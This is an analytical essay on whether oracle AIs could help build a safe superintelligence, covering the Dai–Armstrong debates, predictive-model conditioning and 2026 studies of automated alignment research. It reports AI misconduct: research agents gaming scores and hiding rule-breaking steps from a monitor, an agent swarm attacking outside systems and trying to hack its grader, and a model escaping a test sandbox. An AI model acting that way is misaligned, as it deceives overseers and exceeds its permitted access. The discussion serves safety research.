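Wei Dai, a cryptographer and one of the most persistent critics of oracles in these discussions, thought making superintelligent AI safe amounts to solving philosophy, or at least working out how to solve philosophical problems. He did not expect steady improvements in control methods to achieve this. He pointed out that even an AI under perfect human control could be extremely dangerous, because most humans are not very altruistic or rational.

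His opponent in one exchange, before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared, argued that if 10 to 50 people could solve AI safety in under 50 years, then 100 to 500 only slightly superhuman AIs, running 1,200 times as fast, should solve it in less than a month. At that speed, 50 years of work takes about 15 days.

Dai doubted that the AIs would have the right abilities, because he could easily imagine a system that was very good at achieving goals but could not make progress on consciousness or the foundations of mathematics. The opponent suggested that such a system could predict what human philosophers would conclude. Dai replied that a system able to predict, say, what Yudkowsky would conclude about a problem in logic after a century of undisturbed thought would probably be strongly superintelligent in other fields too, and therefore dangerous.

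The opponent then described much smaller tasks. A researcher might ask for a checkable proof of one lemma, or plan to read one of ten papers, chosen at random, and ask the AI to predict how useful each would seem afterwards. Because the paper is chosen at random, the AI cannot easily influence its score. Dai thought tasks like these would leave most of the philosophical work to humans, so the one-month estimate no longer followed. When the opponent proposed chaining many small tasks together with occasional human checks, Dai objected that the checks would have to be minimal. The numbers support him, since 100 of these AIs would produce 5,000 worker-years of research in 15 days, while 50 people reading full time would put in about two.

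Technical ability might still help indirectly. The opponent suggested using it to build AIs better suited to philosophy, to finish developing human brain emulation, or to write software that detects unintended behaviour. Each reduces r only if people use it well. Dai also expected the same technical ability to speed up the development of dangerous AI even more.

In 2012, Christiano proposed a way to define an AI's goal without solving ethics, by describing a process that would produce the goal. The first step is to collect enough data about a person to specify mathematically how they would respond to anything. The second is to define an ideal setting in which that person could think for as long as they liked, with as much computing power as they needed. The AI's goal is whatever the person would finally write down. This goal is defined even if nobody runs the process, just as the trillion-trillionth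 digit of pi has a definite value even if nobody calculates it.

This resembles coherent extrapolated volition, but it aims at a definition precise enough to give to a machine. The team could ask an oracle to estimate what the process would conclude, compare the results for different people and settings, and look for starting points that lead to disaster. The estimates would be very hard to verify. The mathematical description might also fail to pick out the person, and that person might not become wise by thinking alone for a million years.

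Slepnev cited Christiano's work as evidence that people could already think productively about how to win if oracles came first. Dai replied that the work seemed unrelated to oracles and looked like a possible way to build a Friendly AI directly. If so, it would reduce f as well as r, and would strengthen the case for an oracle only to the extent that the oracle made the approach work better.

### Trial and correction

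Armstrong thought the main advantage of an oracle was that it lets builders experiment. Anyone who builds a Friendly AI directly has to get the theory right without testing it. With an oracle, builders could try out ideas on a working superintelligence that does not act in the world, perhaps including a design for an AI that limits its own impact.

Suppose a theory has a 50 percent chance of containing a fatal flaw, and experiments reveal 60 percent of such flaws in time to correct them. The risk then falls to 20 percent. But some flaws appear only when an AI has real power, like the goal of producing smiles, which looked harmless in ten thousand trials. If half of the flaws are of that kind and experiments never reveal them, the risk falls only to 35 percent.

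Dai objected that a general oracle is an unnecessarily dangerous research tool. He wanted Friendly AI researchers to decide which experiments they needed, weigh the risks, and then build limited AIs for those experiments, or use something other than AI. His objection is persuasive for questions that a limited system can answer. Armstrong's case is strongest for questions about superintelligence itself, such as whether its goals stay fixed as its understanding grows, because a weaker system may not show the problem.

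Armstrong thought oracles would help tremendously only if AI improved at a medium pace. If it improved very fast, there would be no time for experiments, and if it improved slowly, people would have moved on from oracles before AI became dangerous.

### Research from a predictor

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed plan for getting alignment research from an oracle. The oracle is a large language model, which the paper treats as a predictor of text. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, a related post written under Evan Hubinger's guidance, credits the strategy to a writer called Janus.

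People do not ask this predictor for the truth. They give it part of a document, and it predicts the rest. Hubinger and colleagues compare the training text to footage from a camera pointed at the internet. A team can ask the predictor to suppose that the camera recorded a web page announcing a solution to alignment, but cannot ask it to suppose that the solution is correct. (Bengio wants Scientist AI to separate those two things.)

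In a test of this approach, GPT-3.5 was given the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" and wrote that there is no single solution, which is a fair forecast of what a page with that title would contain. When the prompt presented the document as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model wrote an introduction that promised a full solution. The new heading changed the kind of document the model was predicting, and nobody could tell whether the result was its best attempt.

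A skilled team would therefore describe circumstances in which people do unusually good research. It might ask for a page from an alignment forum dated 2050, or for the work of one researcher who has slept well and is in a good mood. Work from many of a researcher's best days could be very helpful even if the predictor were no cleverer than the researcher. The models seemed to treat text with a future date as fiction, which made requests about the future difficult. One model could judge a newspaper article fake if it was dated 2050 but authentic if it was dated 2100. Hubinger and colleagues suggest labelling all training text with its real date and web address to make a future date in a request more believable.

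Predicted researchers could do better than real ones because they can have more time and only have to find the answer, not carry it out. Hubinger and colleagues consider asking an oracle what alignment researchers would write if they survived a nuclear war that stopped AI development for decades. The predicted survivors could do little with their results, but the team using the oracle could apply them without the war taking place.

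The plan's greatest danger is that the predictor may attribute the requested document to an AI. An exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly had human players in 1990, but by 2022 it almost certainly had a computer playing. Similarly, the more impressive the alignment research that people ask for, the more likely the predicted author is to be a superintelligence, possibly an unfriendly one that wrote the document to manipulate its readers. This can happen even if the predictor is neither superintelligent nor hostile, and even its best guess at such a document could be dangerous.

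Suppose the predictor assigns a 1 percent chance that an unfriendly superintelligence exists and would produce whatever document people ask for. If human researchers would otherwise have an even chance of producing the document, the predicted author is unfriendly about 2 percent of the time. If they would have only one chance in 1,000, the figure is 91 percent. Asking for a complete solution written next year is much more like the second case.

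Hubinger and colleagues conclude that unless somebody solves this problem, "we're only safe if we were already going to be safe". If the future is likely to contain unfriendly AIs, predictions of that future are likely to include text those AIs wrote. In that case the oracle would not bring r below f.

Most of the proposed remedies are meant to make a human author more likely. The team can ask about the near future, about a world where a disaster has destroyed the chip factories, or about a past in which powerful AI was less plausible. But every unlikely supposition raises the probability the predictor assigns to a superintelligence faking the evidence. The team can also divide the research into many short tasks. But if each task independently has a 1 percent chance of producing an unfriendly author's text, 200 tasks have an 87 percent chance of producing at least one. Feeding one answer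 into the next request increases the risk, because a year's research appearing overnight is itself a sign that the author may not be human.

They think checkable proofs do not rescue the plan, because people know how to verify almost none of the outputs they would want. They also worry that any checking system would have weaknesses, especially if a human ever reads the output. They plan as if looking at a predicted superintelligence's writing were always fatal. This assumption is cautious for a weak predictor, but it explains why they put so much effort into choosing the question.

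An oracle's predictions could help rule out some bad designs for a Friendly AI, but they could not confirm that a design is good. Hubinger and colleagues would probably trust a forecast that switching on a new AI will lead to obvious ruin. They would not trust a forecast that the world will look good afterwards, because the AI might fake what the cameras show.

They call the limit of the whole approach "max human", which is roughly what any group of very capable people could achieve in perhaps five years under perfect conditions. Beyond that, the predictor would almost have to attribute the work to an AI. They hope this is enough to align the next generation of models, which could then continue the alignment work. If the problem would take people 50 years, as Dai's opponent allowed, five years under perfect conditions would leave most of it unsolved.

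Careless use could also undermine the plan if, for example, a team member asked about their future great-grandchildren out of curiosity and received a manipulative answer. The predictor might also come to believe it is inside a simulation, whose operators could then influence its predictions, and no choice of question can rule this out. Hubinger and colleagues nevertheless considered careful requests of this kind the safest known way to get useful work from AI up to the human ceiling.

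Later writers adopted the general picture more readily than the plan. Bereska and Gavves, in *Taming Simulators*, also emphasise treating models trained on prediction as simulators. A reader of the version posted on the Alignment Forum, *Conditioning Predictive Models*, thought the claim that language models are predictors of the world was extremely strong and did not expect it to be true. The reply was that the more specific claims about how a model reasons backwards from its evidence were only conceptual aids. In a later discussion, *the case for predictive models*, one critic called several of the paper's ideas dubious or overconfident, and argued that waiting for bigger models to use this way would be much riskier than getting more out of small ones.

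The premise has also become harder to satisfy. Hubinger and colleagues warned that if further training turns a model into something other than a predictor, none of their methods for keeping it safe apply. Developers now routinely train models on rewards after training them to predict, and nobody has shown that such models still behave as pure predictors.

The table compares the kinds of help an oracle could give. The last column is a judgement about how much each kind, if it worked, could reduce r compared with building the Friendly AI without that help.

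| Kind of help | What it needs | How far it could lower r |
|---|---|---|
| A complete design | An oracle that is honest and understands human values, and people who have settled what they want | Almost to zero, but a team with such an oracle has nearly solved the problem already |
| A textbook | Readers who can spot a well-hidden gap | A long way if the oracle is honest; it could raise r if not |
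| A design with a proof | A correct formal definition of Friendliness | A long way, but only after people have done what may be the hardest part |
| Formal problems | Questions that a program can check | Moderately, mainly by keeping goals stable and code correct |
| Specifying values | A sound definition of ideal reflection, and trustworthy estimates of its result | Possibly a long way, though few of the estimates could be checked |
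| Experiments | Enough time, and flaws that appear before an AI has real power | Moderately; not at all for flaws that appear only later |
| Predicted human research | A genuine predictor, careful questions and disciplined users | As far as a few years of ideal human work would, and not at all if the predicted authors are unfriendly AIs |
| Forecasts of disaster | A bad design that cannot disguise its effects | A little, by ruling out some designs |

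## How much does present AI help with making AI safe?

Nobody has built the superintelligent oracle of the 2011 dispute, so nobody can measure how much its answers would lower the remaining risk, r. Present AI models come closest, since people can question them in ordinary language and check many of the answers. But developers increasingly train the same models as agents. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now heads Google DeepMind, said in an interview that the aim was less to answer questions better than to build something that takes actions alongside a person (Search Engine Journal, *Google DeepMind Says Gemini Is Evolving From Chatbot To AI Agent*).

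Much of the measured help therefore comes from systems that write and run their own programs. An oracle of the same intelligence might contribute less, though a superintelligent one might contribute far more. The value of r can't be estimated from this evidence, but the evidence shows which parts of the work AI is good at.

### The test question of 2011

AI has now helped to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the two things Slepnev asked his readers to compare in 2011. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, the work took about six weeks. Alpöge steered the search towards certain approaches, Claude proposed and developed arguments, and by the final stages Claude was far ahead of him.

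Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. It runs to about 17 million lines, and the maintainers of Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified it the next day. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools first confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, because a valid proof of a slightly different claim would not settle the hypothesis. Separate programs then rechecked the reasoning, and others confirmed that the proof relied on no unproved assumptions. A mathematician at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no error.

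A second proof, written without AI, shows how much the format matters. Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft with colleagues months earlier, but mathematicians were still working through it after the Lean community had certified the 17 million lines of Claude's proof, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Nobody, including Alpöge, fully understands Claude's proof yet, but people don't need to understand it to know that it is correct.

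Supporters of a narrow oracle hoped for this kind of help. But the proof did not test Slepnev's box, because Claude worked with a mathematician throughout and was not a superintelligence trying to find a proof by any means. Bostrom imagined such a superintelligence turning the solar system into computing hardware to find a proof.

The comparison with Mathlib would fail for a question about values, because no library contains an agreed statement of what a Friendly AI should value. By contrast, mathematicians agreed long ago on what the Riemann hypothesis says, and its formal statement takes up a few lines. A proof that nobody understood would also be a much bigger problem, because people would need to know why the AI's design worked to notice what the statement of its values had left out.

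### Choosing experiments

Most alignment research consists of experiments on AI models, not theorems. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI chooses experiments. The model under test worked much like an oracle, because it could only describe an experiment and interpret the results. A second AI, the same one in every trial, wrote and ran the code.

The eight tasks ranged from selecting training data to making a model resist adversarial prompts. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on a single chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked with the same AI coder but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best expert attempt on each task was the standard for comparison.

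Each model's score is based on the computing time it saved compared with a human expert. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing time to reach a result that the AI reaches in 20, the AI has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, had a multiplier of 2.3, so it would need about 17 hours to match the expert's 40. The 95 percent interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, and one by an expert cost $9,123.

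The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. AI's speed at reaching a good result is improving much faster than its ability to surpass one.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested an older model, Opus 4.8, in two roles. Its multiplier was 0.80 when it did the whole job itself, writing and running its own code, and 0.84 when it could only advise. Restricting the model to advice had no measurable effect on its results, though it nearly doubled the cost. This is some evidence against the worry that an oracle would be much less useful to researchers than an agent. But an AI coder carried out the adviser's suggestions, and a team that refused to use agents at all would have to do that work by hand.

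The tasks were easier to judge than most safety research because every attempt received quick, reliable scores. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant, and the comparison was harsh on the model because the experts had been able to see their scores. Still, most safety questions look more like the version without scores.

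The models also tended not to check whether an improvement was due to chance, which would be dangerous in safety work. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified used a component that was new to the research literature, but neither did any of the human ones. Jaffe and Sherburn did not test whether AI can choose a problem worth working on.

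### Faster research inside the companies

Benchmarks measure what AI can do on selected tasks, but AI companies have also tried to measure whether their research as a whole has sped up. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to a Russian news report, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). AI wrote more than 75 percent of the laboratory's production code, but about 88 percent of changes still needed human revision. People also chose the research directions, planned the experiments and worked out why training runs had failed. An internal index built from 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, 30 percent faster than the earlier rate of 0.091, but DeepMind could not distinguish the difference from chance.

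At the end of November, Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that AI's help in developing its successors had contributed to faster releases and better models, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* adds that he also credited investments made six or seven months earlier and said there had been no sudden change. His remarks and the October report conflict less than they seem to, because a true speed-up of 30 percent would be worth mentioning in an interview but too small to establish from a few months of data. The report is the better evidence, since Kavukcuoglu gave no figures and had new products to promote.

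Anthropic's speed-up looks larger. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. On those figures, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

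METR called these numbers very uncertain. Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave those answers very little weight, because employees had answered with little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the company by the same factor.

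### AI as alignment researcher

All of these figures concern AI research in general. Two studies from 2026 set AI agents to work on alignment itself.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, chose a problem that stands in for people supervising an AI more intelligent than themselves. A weak model labels training examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model has to learn from those labels. The score is the fraction of the way the strong model gets from the weak model's performance to what it could achieve with correct labels. For example, if the weak model is right 60 percent of the time and the strong model could reach 80 percent, a score of 0.5 means the strong model reaches 70 percent.

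Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on a set of human preferences between chatbot replies, and their best score was 0.23. Nine Claude agents working in parallel reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. In the example, those scores correspond to 64.6 and 79.4 percent. The human baseline was modest because the researchers only tuned existing methods. The agents could invent their own and submit answers for scoring as often as they liked.

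The result carried over only partly. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems, but another method failed on programming. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model far larger than those the agents had used. It gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspected they had adapted the method badly, but also noted that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with.

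The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so they could ignore the weak model. The researchers could recognise this as a shortcut because they knew what a real solution should look like. They also had the correct labels, which people supervising a superintelligence would not have.

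In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to train small models to stop doing ten undesirable things, including deceiving people, flattering them and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Teams of five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, searched the literature, proposed training methods, tried them and studied the scores, for up to 48 hours per problem. Their weakest result was on flattery, where they closed 26 percent of the gap to a perfect score, and their strongest was on exploiting loopholes in a goal, where they closed 96 percent. A separate program rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's performance on three tests of general ability.

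For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method. On deception, the average human proposal closed 20 percent of the gap, while the agents averaged 85 percent. These averages overstate the agents' lead. Anthropic says in its summary that the agents' best method for deception did 20 percent better than the best human proposal. The humans also saw no score before submitting their ideas, whereas the agents could learn from each of well over a hundred attempts. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

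These methods carried over better than those in the earlier study. They were still effective on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, on tests the agents had never seen, though even the largest of those models was small by present standards. In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. An oracle-first team would want this kind of help, in which one system makes a more capable one safer.

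The trial covered only the ten measured failures, and nobody tested whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Opus 4.8 also monitored the agents, and found cheating in 39 of about 1,600 records of their work. Some agents had resubmitted the same method to try for a lucky score, and others had hidden a step that broke the rules. Because the same model did the research and the monitoring, the count would miss any kind of cheating that the model fails to recognise. The web version of the study has a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, which describes the result better.

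### Work that nobody can score

Someone had to decide what counts as deception and write the tests for it before the agents could start. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) separates running experiments from conceptual research, which means working out what to aim for and how to measure it. He counts designing tests as conceptual research, even though the same people usually design the tests and run the experiments. Wen and colleagues, drawing on experience, similarly expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from coming up with ideas and testing them to designing good evaluations.

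There is less evidence on AI's conceptual judgement, and it is less favourable. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. On 92 pairs, Fable 5 agreed with the verdict of experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for another human researcher. The benchmark measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which projects will succeed, so a model with better judgement than theirs would also lose points. But nobody has a way to recognise such a model, and the same difficulty arises with an oracle's advice on Friendliness.

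*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how automated safety research could fail even if the AI systems doing the research don't try to sabotage it. They could produce what looks like a solution, while their results and their assessment of the next system's safety contain serious errors that neither they nor the people reviewing the work notice. The team would then go ahead, wrongly confident that it had succeeded.

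This failure could leave r higher than it would have been without the AI's help, because a team with a convincing wrong answer would build when it might have waited without one.

### Could AI help enough before it is too dangerous?

Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic on the document that sets out how Claude should behave, argued for relying on AI's help in two 2025 essays. In *AI for AI Safety* he describes two feedback loops, one in which AI speeds up the development of more capable AI and another in which it speeds up the work that keeps AI safe. He hopes for a "sweet spot", a period when AI is capable enough to transform safety research but not yet able to overpower the people using it. AI's help could be decisive if safety work keeps pace with AI's capabilities during that period.

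Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* says that a central difficulty is evaluating whether the AI's research is any good. He thinks experimental work is much easier to evaluate than conceptual work, and suggests that a large amount of trustworthy experimental work would help people learn how to automate the rest.

Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, has a similar plan. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that he does not think people are ready to align an AI more intelligent than they are. He wants to start by building a model that is as good as human researchers at alignment and that people trust more than themselves to do it, which he calls a "much easier" task. That model would then work on aligning its successors. If each handover independently has a 95 percent chance of going well, ten in a row will all go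 well about 60 percent of the time. The plan therefore needs later models to catch the mistakes of earlier ones instead of inheriting them.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this kind of plan in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that an AI able to solve the alignment problem would already be too dangerous to trust with it. Yudkowsky made a similar argument in his 2010 reply to Christiano.

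The disagreement is over whether AI can become able to solve alignment without also becoming able to deceive and outmanoeuvre people. Both sides can cite the Riemann proof. Yudkowsky said that people had named this result in advance as the "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI, and he compared it to a private company producing a million tons of enriched uranium. But people have used the AI that produced the proof as a research assistant, and the disaster it was supposed to signal has not happened. Understanding AI suggests that the model's ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so it could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

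If that is right, an AI can become very capable in one field well before it becomes generally dangerous, and Carlsmith's period of safe usefulness exists for problems whose solutions can be reliably checked. This is less reassuring about the rest of alignment. Someone who can judge whether an argument about human values is sound probably understands people well, and that understanding is also useful for manipulating them. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have a stronger argument about an AI that solves the whole alignment problem than about one that solves many well-defined pieces of it. The automated studies had ready-made tests and concern only such pieces.

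### Does safety research gain as much as capability research?

AI's help with safety matters less if the same AI speeds up the development of dangerous AI by as much or more. Suppose that, at the present pace, dangerous AI is four years away and making it safe would take ten years. Without AI's help, 40 percent of the safety work is complete when dangerous AI arrives. If AI doubles the speed of both, dangerous AI arrives in two years, and the safety work is still 40 percent complete. To finish in time, safety research would have to speed up two and a half times as much as capability research.

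Present AI may speed up capability research more than safety research, because it helps most with tasks that have a clear score, and capability research has more of them. Nobody knows the real shares, but suppose such tasks make up 80 percent of capability research and 40 percent of safety research. If AI did them ten times faster and nothing else changed, capability research would go 3.6 times faster overall and safety research 1.6 times faster. Cotton-Barratt expects AI agents to take over alignment experiments at about the same time as capability research, but he doesn't see designing the tests as a similarly natural fit for them.

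The published figures don't settle the question because they measure the output of capability research but the input to safety research. METR's estimate for Anthropic concerns how fast the models improve. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the documented working weeks its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September. That increase came from new hires and people moving between teams, and putting far more effort into safety doesn't necessarily bring a company closer to a solution.

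A better study would give the same kind of experts the same AI and matched sets of capability and safety problems, then compare how much the AI helps with each set. TasteVal's method would work if its tasks were divided into capability and safety tasks and included some whose scores the researchers could not see. For problems without an obvious score, the organisers could hide a flaw in a model, such as a secret goal, and record how long teams take to find it with and without AI. They would also have to count the teams that declare a flawed model safe. If AI made teams faster but also made that mistake more common, the speed-up in safety research would be misleading.

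Even a good measurement of how much present AI helps with safety would describe AI that everyone can use for any purpose. A team with the only oracle could choose to use it just for safety questions, so that it helped safety more than other work for as long as nobody else had one.

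## What could go wrong between the first oracle and a Friendly AI?

An oracle's owners may not have it to themselves for long. Wei Dai raised this problem with Stuart Armstrong on LessWrong in 2012. It seemed to him that turning an oracle into an unfriendly AI would take little further work, but that building a Friendly one would take much more, since the builders would still have to solve ethics and he could not see how an oracle would help. He thought it dangerous to push for oracles unless a project could develop one in secret and keep it secret.

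### What Armstrong hoped to gain

Armstrong wanted to find the projects that were heading for an unfriendly AI and persuade their teams to build an oracle instead, and he saw no drawback to that. He was not trying to get more people to build powerful AI. He also thought a working oracle, unlike a genie, would give people time to respond. They would realise that superintelligence was possible and still be alive to do something about the danger, and they might begin to take it seriously, which could help even if the oracle's answers did not.

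Armstrong doubted that anyone would finish a Friendly AI in time. He said other approaches were less likely to turn out safe but more likely to be completed. Another participant could not see how a plan with a lower chance of working could be the better bet. The answer is that a much better chance of finishing can make up for a lower chance of being safe, which resembles Fox and Sotala's argument for rough safety measures. A third participant implied that a less impressive goal can still be worth pursuing if it is achievable.

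Dai asked how it would help if the first powerful AIs were oracles but unfriendly AIs followed immediately. He argued that once the knowledge spread, somebody would fail to contain an oracle or would deliberately turn one into an agent. Armstrong agreed that it would make no sense to warn the world about uncontained oracles and then let everyone have an oracle.

Another participant pointed out that guidelines for building a safe oracle might make it harder to argue that a project should not go ahead. Researchers who notice a danger may become more careful, but if they think the guidelines have dealt with it, they may be worse off than if they had never noticed it. Armstrong replied that getting AI researchers to admit there might be any safety issue was over 90 percent of the battle. Dai thought the right request might be to build no general AI at all.

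Which side of the dispute is right depends on what the projects would otherwise have done. Suppose ten reckless projects each have a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster, or 10 percent if they switch to oracles. If all ten switch, the expected number of disasters falls from three to one. But if the guidelines also encourage twenty projects that would have stayed away to build oracles, each with the same 10 percent risk, the expected number is three again.

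### Why Armstrong wanted a medium pace

Dai also asked how long the window would last. Armstrong answered with his condition about a medium pace of progress.

Suppose the experiments people want to run on an oracle take two years, and people lose interest in oracles after five because machines that act are more useful. If AI goes from informative to dangerous in two weeks, nobody finishes the experiments. If it takes three years, the experiments finish with a year to spare. If it takes fifteen, dangerous machines arrive ten years after people gave up oracles, and may work so differently that the results no longer apply.

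One objection was that slow progress only gives people more time and doesn't change the nature of the problem. That is a fair point about the total danger, but Armstrong was describing where an oracle makes the most difference. Of the three worlds, the slow one could be the safest and still be where an oracle is least useful.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) similarly argues that extra time is worth much more at some stages than at others. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying them to learn how to align later systems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models a very rich source of insight, and believes that one or two extra years spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.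 He also says that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. If he is right about both, the period when extra time would help most began only recently and is already getting shorter.

### Counting only the added danger

The interval risk, g, depends on how dangerous each year is and how many years pass before the Friendly AI is ready. The direct path has dangerous years too, and the direct risk, f, already includes them. Only the danger that an oracle adds or removes should affect the choice.

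Consider the day on which a team would switch on its oracle. A team on the direct path might have eight years of work left at that date, with a 5 percent chance each year that somebody else causes a catastrophe. The table gives the total chance of a catastrophe for this and other combinations. (The numbers are illustrations.)

| Years until the Friendly AI is ready | 5% danger a year | 10% danger a year | 20% danger a year |
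|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 34% | 57% | 83% |
| 4 | 19% | 34% | 59% |
| 2 | 10% | 19% | 36% |

The direct team faces a total danger of 34 percent. An oracle that doubles the yearly danger and halves the remaining work leaves that total unchanged. Dai expected the danger to rise and the work to take about as long, which gives a total of 57 percent or more. Armstrong hoped that experiments, answers and alarm would shorten the work or keep the yearly danger down. Those gains would also have to make up for the time spent building the oracle, while the direct team was already working on the Friendly AI.

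### How long would an oracle stay exclusive?

Armstrong recommended giving military development of AI priority over commercial and academic development, if possible. Dai conceded that knowledge might spread more slowly if the first oracle came from a military project, but noted that armed forces and their contractors seemed no better at network security than everyone else.

The current AI race gives a rough idea of the time available. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese. If oracles followed the same pattern, the first would have a rival within months, and people around the world could be running a similar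 one about a year after it appeared.

That figure is only a rough measure, because it compares countries rather than closed and open models. A team that kept its oracle hidden might also stay ahead longer. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post thinks Chinese companies have begun to fall behind because Anthropic and OpenAI made distillation harder. Distillation means training a model on another model's answers, so an oracle that answered only its owners' questions would be hard to copy this way.

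Someone could steal the oracle before a Friendly AI is built. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters and has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The fixes are reassuring, but before they were made, a thief might have found many openings, even at a company already worried about security.

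A year of exclusive use is not much if the oracle speeds up research only moderately. A team would get two years of work done at twice the normal speed, which is about METR's estimate for Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks, compared with a century of work at a hundred times the normal speed. A team relying on secrecy therefore needs either an oracle far more useful than any present AI or a problem that is already nearly solved.

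### From predictors to agents

Armstrong hoped to turn agent projects into oracle projects, but the AI companies have mostly done the reverse. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, predicted how a piece of text would continue. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, used a similar model to answer questions. In March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins that let ChatGPT use outside services, and a programmer released Auto-GPT, which called the model repeatedly to pursue a goal. Neither made a reliable agent. Anthropic let Claude operate a computer's mouse and keyboard in October 2024, and OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, an agent that used a web browser.

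Companies deliberately went from a predictor to commercial agents in less than five years, because an AI that does the work is more valuable than one that explains how to do it. The change involved no theft or escape. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

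This is evidence against relying on the oracle's owners to keep it an oracle. It is weaker evidence about a team that builds an oracle to help make a Friendly AI, since that team would have a reason to resist the commercial pressure. But the team would also need money, and its employees could leave and build agents elsewhere. A team that builds a Friendly AI directly has less that could be turned into an agent, because it has only theories and components until it finishes.

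The agents have caused some of the alarm that Armstrong expected oracles to cause. Amodei wants to slow down because AI is playing a growing role in building its successors, and because a swarm of agents at OpenAI attacked targets unrelated to its task, including systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* reports that his own company's model, Claude, broke out of a supposedly sealed environment during a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of three real companies.

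People got a warning while they were still alive to act on it, but it came from agents that were already helping to build the next generation.

### What might the owners ask for?

An oracle can do harm even if no one converts it into an agent. Its owners could ask it how to rig an election, ruin a competitor or take over a government, and then carry out the plan themselves.

The direct path is less exposed to misuse by the people who control the AI, at least if it works as its supporters intended. An AI acting on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition would not take orders from the people who built it. Its builders could secretly give it goals that favour themselves, but they would have to decide to do so before switching it on. An oracle's owners could start with good intentions and give in to temptation years later, or lose control of the machine to somebody worse.

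When someone asked how to make sure a Friendly AI team would be altruistic, Armstrong gave three possible answers: do the work ourselves, make altruism normal in the field, or make it in the builders' own interest. All three apply to oracles, but they would have to keep working from the first oracle until a Friendly AI is built.

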